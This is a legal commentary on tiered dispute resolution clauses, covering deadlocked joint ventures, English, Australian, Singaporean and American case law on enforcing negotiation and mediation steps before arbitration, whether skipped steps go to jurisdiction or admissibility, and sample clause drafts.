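Steuer dissented in *In re the Arbitration between Vogel & Lewis*, arguing that people who go into business rely on their own judgment and their partners', and that the more important a question is, the less they should have to accept a stranger's answer. Steuer also argued that if management questions could go to arbitration, either owner could ruin the company by sending the arbitrators one question after another.

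Steuer's point about strangers is reasonable, because an arbitrator who approves the $60 million budget loses nothing if demand falls, while A and B lose their money. A and B also know the plant and its customers better than someone who studies the papers for a few weeks. But an owner who blocks a decision doesn't always bear the full loss either. Vogel stood to gain as a landlord if the company did not buy the building, and B owns part of a rival that might benefit if the plant stays small. In both cases, an outsider with no stake might make a better choice for the company than the owner with the competing interest.

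The more harm a deadlock does, the stronger the argument for having any answer at all. New York Business Divorce, a law blog, notes that owners who otherwise work well together can get stuck on an annual budget, and that the disagreement can then grow into something more damaging. The moving company could have lost its warehouse. The battery plant is better off because the interim rule lets it keep running on $42 million. If it had no budget and could not pay its staff, almost any plausible figure would be better than none.

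A and B could sensibly let an outsider decide large one-off questions, such as whether to build the line, and leave the routine budget to the interim rule. They could also appoint a seventh director from the industry to break ties. That person would follow the plant all year and owe duties to the company, which partly answers the objection that outsiders bear no consequences. But A and B would have to agree on someone, and that person would have the deciding vote whenever they split.

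If the two companies accept no outsider, one may have to buy the other out, or a court may have to dissolve the business. In a Delaware close corporation, though, half of the directors can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint an impartial provisional director with a full vote, even if the shareholders have agreed otherwise. A's three directors could make that request without B, but they would have to show that the split had left the board unable to run the business to the shareholders' advantage. That would be difficult while the plant is operating normally on last year's budget.

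## When do courts hold the parties to the early steps?

Suppose A skips the chief executives' meeting and goes straight to arbitration over the exclusivity promise, and B objects that the contract put negotiation first. A court asks whether the step is certain enough to be an obligation, so that a judge could tell whether A had performed it. It also asks whether the parties made the step a condition precedent, something that must happen before either of them may arbitrate or sue.

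A contract can require an early step without making it a condition of moving to the next one. ICC's Clause C, for example, requires the parties to mediate but lets a party arbitrate while the mediation is going on. The committee step in the Brighton children's hospital contract was a condition, but it was too vague to enforce.

Judges look for much the same signs in every contract:

- "Shall" points to a duty and "may" to an option.
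- The clause describes a process or adopts published rules, so the parties do not have to negotiate about how to negotiate.
- Somebody can appoint the neutral, and the parties know who pays, without a further agreement.
- A time limit tells each side when it is free to move on.
- The clause links the step to the next one, for example by barring arbitration until a set number of days after a request for mediation.

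The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Kajima Construction Europe (UK) Limited & Anor v Children's Ark Partnership Limited* (2023) collects the English tests behind this list. In *Holloway v Chancery Mead* (2007), Ramsey wanted a process that could go ahead without any new agreement, a defined way to choose and pay the neutral, and at least a model of the procedure. In *Tang v Grant Thornton* (2012), Hildyard asked whether a court could identify the minimum each party had to do and when it could stop.

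According to the High Court of Justice's *Emirates Trading Agency LLC v Prime Mineral Exports Private Limited* (2014), Hildyard applied a simpler test to a clause that only bars a claim until some event. The court must be able to tell whether the event has happened. A court can check a 30-day wait against a calendar, but it is much harder to check whether the parties met a duty to negotiate sincerely during those 30 days.

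### How English judges came to enforce some early steps

The English reluctance goes back to *Walford v Miles*, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in 1992. The owners of a company had agreed orally to negotiate its sale with only one set of buyers. They sold it to another party, and the first buyers sued. Lord Ackner held that a bare agreement to negotiate has no legal content. Each side may pursue its own interest, which includes threatening to leave, or leaving, in the hope of a better offer, so a judge cannot decide whether a party had a proper reason to stop.

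Ackner accepted that a seller can validly promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period. A court can check that promise by asking whether the seller talked to a rival buyer before the period ended.

A decade later, the High Court distinguished mediation from bare negotiation in *Cable & Wireless Plc v IBM United Kingdom Ltd* (2002). IBM had agreed to supply Cable & Wireless with computer services worldwide for 12 years. An independent firm compared IBM's charges with market prices and reported that they were too high. Cable & Wireless claimed between £31.5 million and £45 million, but IBM called the report fundamentally flawed.

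The contract sent disputes through three levels of management. If the managers could not agree, the parties had to attempt in good faith to settle through a procedure recommended by CEDR, the London mediation body. The managers failed to agree, but Cable & Wireless refused to mediate and asked the court to interpret the contract.

Colman said that a promise merely to attempt a settlement in good faith would have been unenforceable. But CEDR's published model procedure set out the mediator's role, required each side to send a case summary and documents two weeks ahead, and dealt with fees. A court could easily see whether a party had helped to appoint a mediator, sent the papers and attended the first meeting. Either party could withdraw after that. Colman admitted that this might seem a "somewhat slender basis" for treating the clause differently from a promise to negotiate, but thought that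 judges should not go looking for uncertainty in clauses of this kind.

The same clause let either party sue during the mediation, and Cable & Wireless argued that it therefore could not be binding. Colman disagreed, because a party can file a claim and mediate at the same time. The company also argued that only a court could settle what the contract meant. Colman replied that parties who choose mediation know it aims at a deal both can accept, not a ruling on their exact rights. He adjourned the claim until the parties had tried mediation.

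Cable & Wireless and IBM mediated in early December 2002 but settled nothing, according to the High Court of Justice's *Cable & Wireless Plc v IBM United Kingdom Ltd* (2003). The case was back before Colman on 13 December, nine weeks after the order. That was a fairly short delay for a dispute whose full trial the lawyers later expected to last eight to ten weeks.

In *Sulamerica v Enesa* (2012), an insurance case, the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a mediation clause because it named no mediation provider and set out no process. The court had little doubt that the parties meant the clause to bind them. They had promised to seek an amicable settlement by mediation before any arbitration, though either could end the mediation by notice and it otherwise lapsed after 90 days.

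*Emirates* went further than any earlier English case, because the judge enforced a duty simply to talk. A buyer had agreed to take iron ore under a long-term contract, but took less than it should have in the first year and none in the second. On 1 December 2009 the seller ended the contract and claimed about $45 million. The contract said the parties "shall first seek to resolve the dispute or claim by friendly discussion". If they found no solution "for a continuous period of 4 (four) weeks", the seller could go to arbitration, which it did in June 2010. The buyer told the court that the arbitrators had no power to hear the claim, because the companies had not held four continuous weeks of talks.

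Teare read "shall" as making the discussions compulsory, but the clause said only that a party "may" notify the other that it wanted to talk, so formal notice was optional. The four weeks had to pass without a solution, but the talks themselves could last just a day. This made sense because the clause also covered small disputes, such as one about the specification of a cargo.

Teare then held that the duty was enforceable. The parties in *Walford* had no concluded contract, but these companies did, and they had agreed how to handle disputes under it. Good faith meant fair, honest and genuine discussions aimed at a settlement, and a party that refused to talk at all would plainly breach the duty.

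The buyer lost the case even though it had won its point of law. The companies had met in Goa on 1 and 2 December, and again in February and March. The buyer objected that nobody at the December meeting had discussed the $45 million claim as such. Teare answered that the buyer had spent the meeting trying to keep the contract in force, and that doing so would have eliminated most of the claim.

Under *Emirates*, a duty to hold friendly discussions can be enforceable even if the contract sets out no procedure, but under *Sulamerica*, a duty to mediate with no procedure is not. Teare explained that two companies can talk without help, but cannot mediate until somebody has chosen a mediator.

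A drafter should be careful about relying on *Emirates*, which was decided by a single High Court judge. Nine years later, Coulson surveyed the law for the Court of Appeal in *Kajima* without mentioning *Emirates*, and his starting point was still that a promise to settle amicably before arbitration is not legally enforceable.

### Kajima: a condition that nobody could tell was met

The hospital trust hired Children's Ark in June 2004, and Children's Ark hired Kajima on the same day. The two contracts contained nearly identical dispute schedules, which sent every dispute to a committee of members from the trust and Children's Ark. This made sense for disputes between the trust and Children's Ark, but Kajima had no seat on the committee.

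Kajima finished the building in April 2007, and the contract gave Children's Ark 12 years to sue. After the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, owners across Britain checked their cladding and fire barriers, and in 2018 Kajima learned of concerns about the hospital. It agreed to do repairs at its own expense without admitting liability. Three days before the 12 years ran out, the companies signed a standstill agreement that extended the deadline, and they later extended it again to 29 December 2021.

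On 30 November 2021 Kajima refused any further extension. The trust would not discuss its losses until the repairs were finished, and they were not. Children's Ark sued on 21 December, mainly to recover whatever it might owe the trust, which it put at about £14 million or more. In February 2022 Children's Ark asked for a two-month pause to complete the committee step, and Kajima asked the court to dismiss the case. If the case were dismissed, a new claim against Kajima would probably have been too late.

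The trial judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Kajima that the committee step was a condition precedent, so a dispute could go to court only if it had first gone to the committee and remained unresolved. But she found the step too uncertain to enforce. The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Kajima's appeal, though its members did not agree on all the reasons.

Coulson found problems throughout the process, and Holroyde agreed. The contract did not describe what the committee would do with a dispute or what Kajima had to contribute, but it made the committee's decisions "final and binding". If those decisions bound Kajima, its opponents would be judging a case in which Kajima had no right to speak or see the documents. Kajima's own lawyer had to argue that they did not bind it, but then the compulsory process had no apparent use.

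The contract also set no definite end to the step. The committee's 10 days were only a target, and no term covered what would happen if the committee met and asked for more time, once or repeatedly.

A step can therefore be a condition and still be unenforceable. It is a condition if the parties intended it to be, and these parties clearly meant disputes to go to the committee before going to court. But a court can enforce the condition only if someone can tell when it has been met. Otherwise, enforcing the clause might keep a claimant out of court for as long as the other side could argue that the process was still going on.

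During the hearing, Kajima's lawyer argued more simply that the condition required only a letter referring the dispute to the committee. On that reading, Children's Ark could have sent the letter and sued 30 minutes later. Coulson thought this pointless and declined to enforce one workable part of a procedure that failed as a whole.

Popplewell, the third judge, was more willing to save the clause and thought its only fatal defect was the missing end point. In Popplewell's view, the committee's role was to mediate and it could not impose anything on Kajima, while the duty to run the process in good faith implied that Kajima could take part. The committee could also set its own procedure without the parties' agreement. This seems the better reading of how the committee could have worked, but it requires a court to supply much that the drafters left out.

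If the step had been enforceable, Coulson would have paused the case, not thrown it out. English courts had usually done this, including in a 2019 case where mediation was a condition precedent. The only case counsel found in which a court threw out the claim involved a man who had unreasonably sued in Swansea when the contract required London. Children's Ark had behaved reasonably, because the trust wanted to wait for the repairs and Kajima itself had asked for negotiations to wait. The specialist construction court's guide similarly advises claimants to file the claim and ask for a pause if they are running out of time to complete its pre-court procedure.

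Popplewell saw no presumption in favor of a pause. If the condition had only been to start the committee process, he would have been strongly inclined to throw the claim out, because Children's Ark had a month to send the referral and nothing prevented it from doing so. A claimant facing a deadline should therefore do whatever part of the step it can before filing.

Kajima's parent company had guaranteed Kajima's obligations in a separate document with no committee step, and the court held that Children's Ark's claim on the guarantee would have survived in any event. The parties settled the whole dispute 12 days after the appeal hearing, before the judges published their decision.

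### Ropa: a step the parties could choose to skip

*Ropa v Kharis Solutions* (2026) concerned two joint ventures in which Ropa was to provide working capital and Kharis was to run a care and nursing home business. According to Hogan Lovells' *English court requires parties to arbitrate where tiered dispute resolution clause*, the agreements called for "friendly consultation" if a dispute arose. If consultation did not resolve the dispute, it "may be submitted to mediation", and if mediation failed or was unavailable, it "will be submitted" to arbitration.

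Ropa served notice of arbitration before any mediation, and Kharis resisted, but the court ordered Kharis to arbitrate. The word "may" in the clause made mediation optional, and the clause did not set out how mediation would happen. Greenberg Traurig's *Recent Court Decisions in England and Wales* explains that the parties would still have had to agree on a mediator, or on who would appoint one, and on who would pay the fees and other costs.

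Kharis also argued that arbitration was not compulsory for this dispute because only disputes that had been through mediation could go to arbitration, and the rest belonged in court. The judge rejected this reading because it would let a party choose between a court and an arbitrator by deciding whether to mediate, and one dispute under the agreement could go to court while another went to arbitration.

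The arguments Hogan Lovells reports were about mediation. The duty of friendly consultation could hardly have blocked the arbitration either, unless it had a deadline like the four weeks in *Emirates*. Without a deadline, it was close to the bare promise to negotiate that Ackner rejected in *Walford*, and nobody could have shown when the consultation had ended.

### Can a court police good faith?

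Ackner's argument rests on how negotiators behave. If B's chief executive leaves the room after an hour, that may be a refusal to negotiate or a tactic to get a better offer, and B need not explain which. Lord Denning had argued in a 1975 case that even if a judge could identify a breach, nobody could estimate the damages, because nobody knows whether the talks would have succeeded or on what terms.

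Some Australian judges used to agree. Kerin Benson Lawyers' *Agreements to Negotiate in Good Faith* (2015) reports that in a 1991 case, a judge named Handley called a promise to negotiate in good faith "illusory" because each party negotiates at its own discretion.

The New South Wales Court of Appeal gave the main reply in *United Group Rail Services Limited v Rail Corporation New South Wales* (2009). A contract to design and build trains required the parties to meet and "undertake genuine and good faith negotiation" before arbitration. Allsop held that this was enforceable because the companies had promised to limit a negotiator's usual freedom to leave at any time for any reason. Many breaches would be hard to prove, but some would be obvious. For example, a company would break the promise if it pretended to negotiate after deciding not to pay a claim it knew to be good. Its aim would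 be to force its opponent into an arbitration the opponent could not afford. Courts could award damages for a breach, since they already compensate people for losing a valuable chance.

Allsop made the duty more definite by narrowing it to discussions of rights under an existing contract. A judge could then compare what the parties said with what they honestly believed they owed. In *Emirates*, Teare adopted most of this reasoning but thought it unrealistic to limit the discussions to those rights. Companies often settle by trading things unrelated to their legal rights, and finding such trades is a large part of a mediator's skill.

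Teare was right about how disputes settle, but the point weakens the case for enforcement, because a judge can test little except the parties' honesty once they may bring in any commercial interest they like.

In the exclusivity dispute, A and B would be discussing what B promised, so Allsop's reasoning fits. The budget dispute is not about rights, and B can honestly refuse to spend $60 million for almost any business reason. However, in a case that Teare discussed, Singapore's Court of Appeal enforced a promise to try in good faith to agree a new rent. The court distinguished *Walford* because the landlord and tenant already had a contract. A similar argument might support a duty to negotiate the plant's budget, though it would be hard to prove that B had broken it.

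Another, more modest reply to Ackner is that a court can check whether a chief executive attended a meeting, whether a company sent its documents to the mediator, or whether 45 days have passed, without judging anyone's sincerity. The court in *Cable & Wireless* relied on duties of this kind. A party can still attend, listen politely and refuse everything. Even so, a compulsory meeting can help when both sides are willing to talk but neither wants to look weak by suggesting it, and the time limit caps the delay when one of them is stalling.

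### Other countries

Australian courts have mostly followed *United Group Rail*. Mondaq's *North East Solution Pty Ltd v Masters Home Improvement Australia Pty Ltd* reports that in a 2016 Victorian case, Justice Croft said the authorities establish that an agreement to negotiate reasonably and in good faith is certain enough to enforce. Singapore's courts take a similar view, and in the *Lufthansa* litigation they treated a series of agreed steps as binding.

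Courts in continental Europe also look for a defined process, according to Long's *A Comparative Analysis of the Enforcement of Multi-tier Dispute Resolution Clauses*. France's highest civil court declined to enforce a clause that called for an amicable settlement without explaining how to attempt one. In 2016 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court enforced a conciliation step that adopted the ICC's rules. Those rules required the parties to hold a discussion, and one side had ended the process before that happened, so the court could identify what was missing.

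Some American courts have refused arbitration to a party that skipped an earlier step. In *Kemiron Atlantic v. Aguakem* (2002), a federal appeals court kept a dispute in court because neither company had asked for the mediation that their contract required first. Courts in the United States and Hong Kong now usually let the arbitrators decide objections that a step was skipped.

### When a court orders mediation without a clause

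A party with a weak mediation clause, or none, may still go to mediation if the dispute reaches court. In New South Wales, a statute lets courts order mediation and requires the parties to take part in good faith. A party that does not may have to pay costs. Allsop cited this statute in *United Group Rail*. It counts against the view that judges cannot enforce good faith, since the legislature has already asked them to.

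English judges encouraged mediation long before they clearly had the power to compel it. In *Cable & Wireless* (2002), Colman said that the Commercial Court commonly ordered parties to attempt mediation, though the wording of the orders was not mandatory. Judges had occasionally made these orders when both sides objected, and some of those cases settled, to the parties' surprise.

In *Churchill v Merthyr Tydfil* (2023), the Court of Appeal confirmed that a judge may order unwilling parties to try to settle outside court, or pause the case while they do, if the order is proportionate and leaves their right to a trial intact. In that case, a homeowner had sued a council over Japanese knotweed without first using its complaints procedure.

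This power makes a vague clause less harmful when the last step is litigation. It helps companies like A and B much less, because their contract ends in arbitration and a court generally manages only the cases before it. Courts also use the power late, after one side has already paid lawyers to prepare a claim.

### Three drafts of one clause

Suppose A and B want to mediate before arbitrating, and their lawyers produce three versions under English law.

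- Soft draft: "The parties will consult in a friendly manner about any dispute and may refer it to mediation. Any remaining dispute will go to arbitration."
- Bare draft: "The parties shall attempt in good faith to settle any dispute by mediation before either of them starts an arbitration."
- Full draft: "The parties shall refer any dispute to mediation under the ICC Mediation Rules. Neither party may start an arbitration until 45 days after either of them has filed a request for mediation. Either party may then do so, whether or not a mediation has taken place. A party may start an arbitration sooner if its claim would otherwise expire."

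| | Soft draft | Bare draft | Full draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is mediation compulsory? | No, "may" | Yes, "shall" | Yes, "shall" |
| Is there a process? | No | No | Yes, in ICC's rules |
| Can someone appoint the mediator if the parties disagree? | No | No | Yes, ICC's centre |
| When does the step end? | Not stated | Not stated | 45 days after the request |
| Does the clause bar an early arbitration? | No | Yes, in its wording | Yes, with an exception for expiring claims |
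| Could A arbitrate at once? | Yes | Probably | No, unless its claim is about to expire |

The soft draft is close to the clause in *Ropa*. A could start an arbitration the day after the dispute arose, and B would have little basis to object.

The bare draft is the most dangerous because it looks binding. Like the clause in *Sulamerica*, it shows that the parties meant to mediate first but gives them no way to choose a mediator. A would probably be free to arbitrate, though B could spend months arguing otherwise. Even Teare, who enforced a duty to hold friendly discussions, considered a mediation clause incomplete if it neither named a mediator nor provided a way to appoint one. Adding "under the ICC Mediation Rules" would fix most of the problem.

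The full draft should pass both tests. ICC's rules supply the process and the appointment, and a judge can count the 45 days without assessing how sincerely anyone negotiated. If A files its request on 1 March 2027, it can arbitrate from 15 April even if B never replies. The draft's last sentence addresses the problem Children's Ark faced by letting A follow the contract without losing its claim.

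Hogan Lovells suggests asking whether a contract needs early steps at all, because companies can always agree to mediate once a dispute arises. But both companies must be willing, and B may not be, so the full draft is worth having for A and B. A plain arbitration clause would serve them better than the bare draft.

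## What happens when a party skips a step, and who decides?

Suppose A starts its arbitration over exclusivity on 10 May 2027, a week before the 45-day mediation period ends. B objects, but the arbitrators let the case continue, and in April 2029 they order B to sell its stake in the rival. B now wants a judge to review A's early start. Whether a judge will do so depends on how the law classifies B's objection.

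An objection to jurisdiction denies that the tribunal has power to decide the dispute at all. B would raise one by arguing that it never signed the arbitration clause, or that the clause does not cover the budget. An objection to admissibility accepts the tribunal's power but denies that the claim is ready to be heard. A court can decide a jurisdictional objection afresh and annul the award if it disagrees with the arbitrators, but their ruling on admissibility is normally final, even if a judge would have ruled the other way.

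Statutes seldom draw this line. Well over 100 jurisdictions, including Hong Kong, base their arbitration law on the Model Law, a template from the United Nations trade law commission. The Model Law lets a court annul an award on a short list of grounds. One is that the award deals with a dispute outside "the terms of the submission to arbitration", and another is that the arbitral procedure departed from what the parties agreed. A losing party has to fit its complaint about a skipped step under one of these.

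### *C v D*: a letter to the wrong person

The leading case, the Hong Kong Court of Appeal's *C v. D* (2022), concerns two anonymized companies. In 2011, C, from Hong Kong, and D, from Thailand, agreed to launch a satellite together. It carried 28 transponders, the devices that relay broadcasts, and each company had half. C could take control of D's half only in an emergency, to protect the satellite.

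In 2016 China's broadcasting regulator noticed video from D's half reaching China and told C to have the foreign television on that half shut down. The contract obliged D to stop transmitting "specific broadcast content" if the Chinese authorities asked. D replied that this request was not specific, and won a first arbitration on that point in 2017. In late 2018 D began sending video again. On 6 December C gave D until 3 p.m. to stop, and at 3:33 p.m. C switched off two of D's transponders.

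Under the dispute clause, the parties "shall attempt in good faith promptly" to resolve any dispute by negotiation. Either party "may" refer the dispute to the two chief executives by written notice, and they must then meet within 10 business days. If the parties cannot resolve the dispute within 60 business days of a written request "for such negotiation", either can take it to arbitration in Hong Kong. The clause does not make clear whether "such negotiation" means any negotiation or only the chief executives' meeting.

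On 24 December D's chief executive wrote to the chairman of C's board, with copies to the other directors, asking the board to restore the transponders and offering to bring in senior management "if necessary". C's chief executive saw the letter only because the chairman passed on a copy. C's lawyers answered that the matter did not concern the directors and that any notice under the clause should go to the chief executive. D sent no such notice and filed for arbitration on 18 April 2019. C objected that the tribunal had no jurisdiction.

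The three arbitrators heard that objection together with the question of who had broken the contract. In April 2020 they ruled that negotiation was compulsory, that the chief executives' meeting was optional, and that the December letter was a good enough request. They also found C liable for switching off the transponders. C asked the courts to annul the award.

Lam, the judge at first instance, rejected C's challenge in 2021. C did not deny that it had agreed to arbitrate disputes of this kind. It argued only that D had started the arbitration too early. The companies had chosen a tribunal and argued that point fully there, and Lam thought it unlikely that they had meant to argue it again before a judge.

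Both sides accepted that the written request and the 60 days were a condition precedent. In ordinary contract law, a duty that depends on a condition does not arise until the condition is met. C's lawyer, Benjamin Yu, argued on appeal that until then C had not consented to arbitrate, and that without consent the tribunal had no power over it.

The Court of Appeal called this an over-simplification. Parties can agree to arbitrate whether one of them sent the right letter, just as they can agree to arbitrate disputes about a satellite. The clause covered "any" dispute relating to the agreement and did not exclude this one.

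The case reached the Court of Final Appeal in 2023, and all five judges dismissed C's appeal. Reed Smith's *Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal rules on stepped arbitration clauses* reports that Ribeiro, who gave the leading judgment, found the condition precedent argument "untenable". Everyone agreed there was a condition, and the dispute was about who should make the final decision on whether D had met it.

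According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Milestone Arbitration Judgment From Hong Kong's Highest Court Brings Greater Certainty* (2023), written by the lawyers who acted for D, the court also went further than the judges below by adopting a presumption that conditions of this kind concern admissibility. The parties can displace it only in express and unequivocal terms. The presumption draws on *Fiona Trust*, a 2007 House of Lords decision in which Lord Hoffmann assumed that rational business people want one tribunal to settle all their disputes.

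In the Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal's *C v D* (2023), Gummow agreed with the result but thought the two labels an unnecessary distraction, because under the statute, the only question is what the parties submitted to arbitration. Chief Justice Cheung replied that another section lets courts review a tribunal's early ruling on its "jurisdiction", so judges have to decide what that word covers anyway.

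C had spent just over three years in court, and the first two courts never ruled on whether a letter to the chairman was enough. C also had to pay D's costs on the indemnity basis, which covers more of the winner's bill than the usual scale.

### The same answer in England and the United States

A mining contract between SL Mining and Sierra Leone allowed either side to start arbitration if three months of attempted settlement failed. Sierra Leone complained that the company had filed too soon. In *Sierra Leone v SL Mining* (2021), the English judge Burton held that a court may intervene when the objection is that a claim does not belong in arbitration, but that arbitrators are better placed to decide whether a claim has arrived too early. He saw no difference between a clause that forbids arbitration "unless X" and one that allows it "in the event of X".

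The facts were even less favourable to the objecting party in *NWA & Anor v NVF & Ors* (2021), which the England and Wales High Court decided later that year. The dispute concerned patents for life-size video holograms that appear to share a stage with real people. The contract required the parties to "first seek settlement" by mediation under the LCIA's procedure, and allowed arbitration if they had not settled within 30 days of the start of the mediation. The claimants requested arbitration and proposed mediation on the same day. They asked the LCIA to pause the arbitration before a tribunal was appointed, so that the mediation could take place.

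Their opponents did not respond to that proposal, and the claimants repeated it several times over the next ten months. One opponent refused to mediate because they considered the claim out of time, and the other denied being a party to the contract. Both then told the court that the arbitrator had no jurisdiction because the claimants had not sought mediation first. Calver called this "a highly unattractive stance" but accepted that they were entitled to take it if the contract supported them.

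Calver held that it did not, because a dispute the parties fail to settle is still the same dispute, so skipping the mediation does not turn it into one they never agreed to arbitrate. Whether mediation was a condition, and whether the claimants had broken it, were questions for the arbitrator. This is a change from *Emirates*, where the court decided such a question itself.

The American authority is the US Supreme Court's decision in *BG Group plc v. Republic of Argentina* (2014). BG Group, a British company, had bought a stake in the gas distributor for Buenos Aires. Argentine law set the distributor's tariffs in dollars, but during the economic crisis of 2001 and 2002 Argentina converted them to pesos at one peso to the dollar, when the market rate was about three. The distributor's profits became losses. A treaty between Britain and Argentina let an investor go to arbitration after 18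 months in the local courts. BG Group went straight to arbitration in 2003, and the tribunal awarded it $185 million.

A federal appeals court threw out the award because BG Group had never sued in Argentina, but the Supreme Court restored it. Writing for the majority, Justice Breyer said that judges presumptively decide whether a party is bound by an arbitration clause and what kinds of dispute it covers. Arbitrators presumptively decide whether a party has met procedural conditions such as time limits, notices and earlier steps. He treated the 18-month litigation requirement as procedural because it determined when the duty to arbitrate arose, not whether it existed.

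American courts still review such rulings lightly. The justices checked whether the arbitrators had been interpreting the treaty or applying their own idea of justice. They hinted that they might not have excused BG Group if the decision had been theirs, but they let the ruling stand. *Kemiron*, in which an appeals court decided the matter itself, is hard to reconcile with this approach.

### The case for letting a judge decide

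Older English law favoured C. In *Smith v Martin* (1925), which the Hong Kong Court of Appeal describes, a building contract barred most arbitrations until the works were complete. The builder arbitrated before then and won, but the employer persuaded the English Court of Appeal that the arbitrator had no authority. Both judges said they regretted the result. In *NWA*, Calver distinguished *Smith* because its clause was unusually clear that no arbitration could begin before completion. In 2021 a Hong Kong judge considered a similar clause in a subcontract but still sent the parties to arbitration, leaving the tribunal to decide whether it was too early.

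Singapore's Court of Appeal gave the modern version of the argument in *International Research Corp v Lufthansa Systems* (2013). The contract required disputes to go through three committees, each more senior than the last, before arbitration. The companies had met and corresponded about the dispute, but not in those committees. The court held that parties who agree on specific steps as preconditions must carry out those steps, and that other meetings did not count. Since the agreement to arbitrate depended on those steps, the tribunal had no jurisdiction. The court also found, as a separate ground, that the company resisting arbitration had never agreed to the arbitration clause.

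This reasoning makes sense, but it confuses whether a step is compulsory with who decides whether it was performed. Two companies that spell out who must meet, and in what order, presumably care about it, and a judge who accepts some other meeting is rewriting their contract. Even so, the parties can make a step compulsory and still leave the arbitrators to decide whether anyone performed it.

The Singapore court has itself moved towards that view. In *BBA v BAZ* (2020), it distinguished objections to the tribunal, based on a lack of consent to arbitration, from objections to the claim, based on a defect in it. In *BTN v BTP*, the same year, it listed conciliation before arbitration among the matters of admissibility. But the cases concerned a limitation period and the effect of an earlier decision, not a skipped step, so the court did not have to overrule *Lufthansa*. A missed committee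 meeting could therefore still harm a company's position in a Singapore arbitration.

Chief Justice Roberts's dissent in *BG Group* best states the argument from consent. BG Group was not a party to the treaty, which was between Britain and Argentina. Roberts read the treaty as a standing offer from Argentina to British investors, which an investor accepts by first suing in the local courts. In his view, BG Group had no arbitration agreement because it had not done that, and only a judge could decide otherwise. The majority replied that the provision looked like a rule about when arbitration could begin, and that nothing in the treaty made it a condition of Argentina's consent. The dissent's argument is much weaker for a contract like A and B's, because both companies signed the arbitration clause on the first day.

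### What a tribunal can do about a skipped step

Arbitrators who are left to decide the question can still act on a skipped step. The mildest useful response is to pause the case while the parties complete it. Stevens & Bolton's *Failure to mediate does not invalidate tribunal's jurisdiction* recommends that a party that still wants to mediate ask for a pause instead of challenging the tribunal's power. Coulson preferred the same remedy in *Kajima*.

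A court can enforce a skipped step without ending the arbitration, as the Swiss Federal Supreme Court did in the 2016 case about conciliation under ICC's rules. It treated the objection as one it could review and overturned the tribunal's decision to carry on, but it only suspended the arbitration so that the conciliation could take place. If an arbitration is ended instead, the claim might expire before the claimant can start again, and both sides would have to pay for a new tribunal.

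French state courts are stricter. The Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, held in 2003 that a claim is inadmissible if the claimant has skipped a compulsory conciliation. In 2014 it added that the claimant cannot fix this by conciliating after suing. Once the first case has been withdrawn or dismissed, the claimant must complete the step and file again. Conciliation suspends the limitation period, but this does not help a claimant who sued on the last possible day without starting conciliation.

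Money is another possible remedy. Arbitrators usually have wide powers over costs, and can make a party that skipped a step pay for the hearing about it. Damages are harder to get. If A had refused to mediate, B could argue that it lost a chance to settle. Suppose mediation had a 40% chance of success, and success would have saved B $500,000 in lawyers' fees. The lost chance would be worth $200,000, less what the mediation would have cost. But B would have to prove a figure like that 40%, which is the difficulty Lord Denning raised.

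Sometimes a skipped step should be excused. The arbitrators in *BG Group* excused the 18 months because Argentina had made its courts nearly useless for resolving such disputes. A decree suspended final judgments in these cases for 180 days, and the government excluded companies that sued from the talks on renegotiating their contracts. If the requirement had been absolute, Argentina could have avoided arbitration by closing its courts.

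A party can also give up its right to a step. Lexis Legal News (2021) reported that Sierra Leone demanded that SL Mining file its request before the three months were over, then complained that the company had filed too early. According to K&L Gates' *English Court Dismisses Jurisdiction Challenge to ICC Arbitration Award* (2021), the judge held that Sierra Leone had waived the point, so it would have lost even if the objection had concerned jurisdiction.

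Tribunals should be slower to accept a claimant's prediction that talks would be futile. Most people who are about to sue believe talks would fail, and court-ordered mediation has proved some of them wrong. An opponent's refusal of repeated invitations to talk, as in *NWA*, is much better evidence.

### Do the early steps lose their force?

Yu complained that if judges will not review these rulings, the parties do not get the procedure they agreed on, however clearly they wrote it. A claimant in a hurry can file early and hope that the arbitrators overlook the skipped step, and if they are wrong to do so, no judge will correct the mistake.

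This is a fair criticism of how some tribunals handle the objection. In both *C v D* and *BG Group*, the arbitrators ruled on it in the same award as the merits. By then the parties had paid for the hearing that negotiation was meant to avoid, and pausing the case to negotiate would have been pointless.

Annulling the award could not have given them that back either. D would have had to write another letter, this time to the right person, wait 60 business days, and pay for a second hearing on the same two transponders. The Hong Kong Court of First Instance noted in *C v. D* (2021) that the chief executives had already met in Singapore in June 2019, while the arbitration was under way, and that the companies negotiated throughout it. BG Group would have had to start 18 months of litigation in the Argentine courts more than ten years after it first asked for arbitration. The appeals court that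 would have required this did not disagree with the tribunal about the tariffs.

EGA Legal's *NWA & Anor v NVF & Ors* notes that the claim had become time-barred by the time of the challenge. If the award had been set aside because no mediation took place, the claimants could not have brought the claim again, and the parties who had refused to mediate would have escaped it.

Courts could avoid much of this waste by reviewing the objection early, but for a skipped step the review would often take longer than the step itself. C and D litigated for 37 months about a negotiation period of roughly 12 weeks. Hong Kong's statute already allows early review for true questions of jurisdiction. If the tribunal rules at the outset that it has jurisdiction, the objecting party can go to court then. Extending this to skipped steps would give a party that wanted delay a way to get it before the arbitration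 had begun.

So a prompt ruling from the tribunal and a short pause would protect an early step better. A and B could write this into their contract: "A party must raise any objection to a missed step in its first reply. The tribunal shall rule on the objection before anything else. If it upholds the objection, it shall pause the case until the step is complete, and the party that filed early shall pay the cost of the delay." In the example, B would get its missing week of mediation in the summer of 2027, when the mediation might still help.

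A and B could instead make every early step a condition of their consent to arbitrate. Cheung's opinion confirms that parties may do this if their wording is clear enough, and a court would then have the final say. A and B probably wouldn't want that, because B could object in May 2027, lose the objection, defend the case for two years, and then ask a judge to annul the award because A had filed seven days early.

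## When does expert determination suit a technical dispute, and how final is the answer?

B loses the kiln dispute when the chemist reports on 28 June 2027, but it still believes its own laboratory's lower figure. If the chemist had been an arbitrator, a statute would list the grounds on which B could challenge the decision. There is generally no such statute for expert determination, so B has to rely on the contract and on how judges have interpreted similar contracts.

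### How an expert differs from an arbitrator

Arbitrators and experts both get their power from the parties' agreement, but only an arbitrator's power is also supported and limited by a statute, such as England's Arbitration Act 1996. Lord Justice Thomas explained in *Barclays Bank Plc v Nylon Capital LLP* (2011), a Court of Appeal case about a hedge fund manager's profits, that expert determination has no procedural code. Unless the parties specify a procedure, the expert chooses one, and a complaint that it was unfair rarely succeeds.

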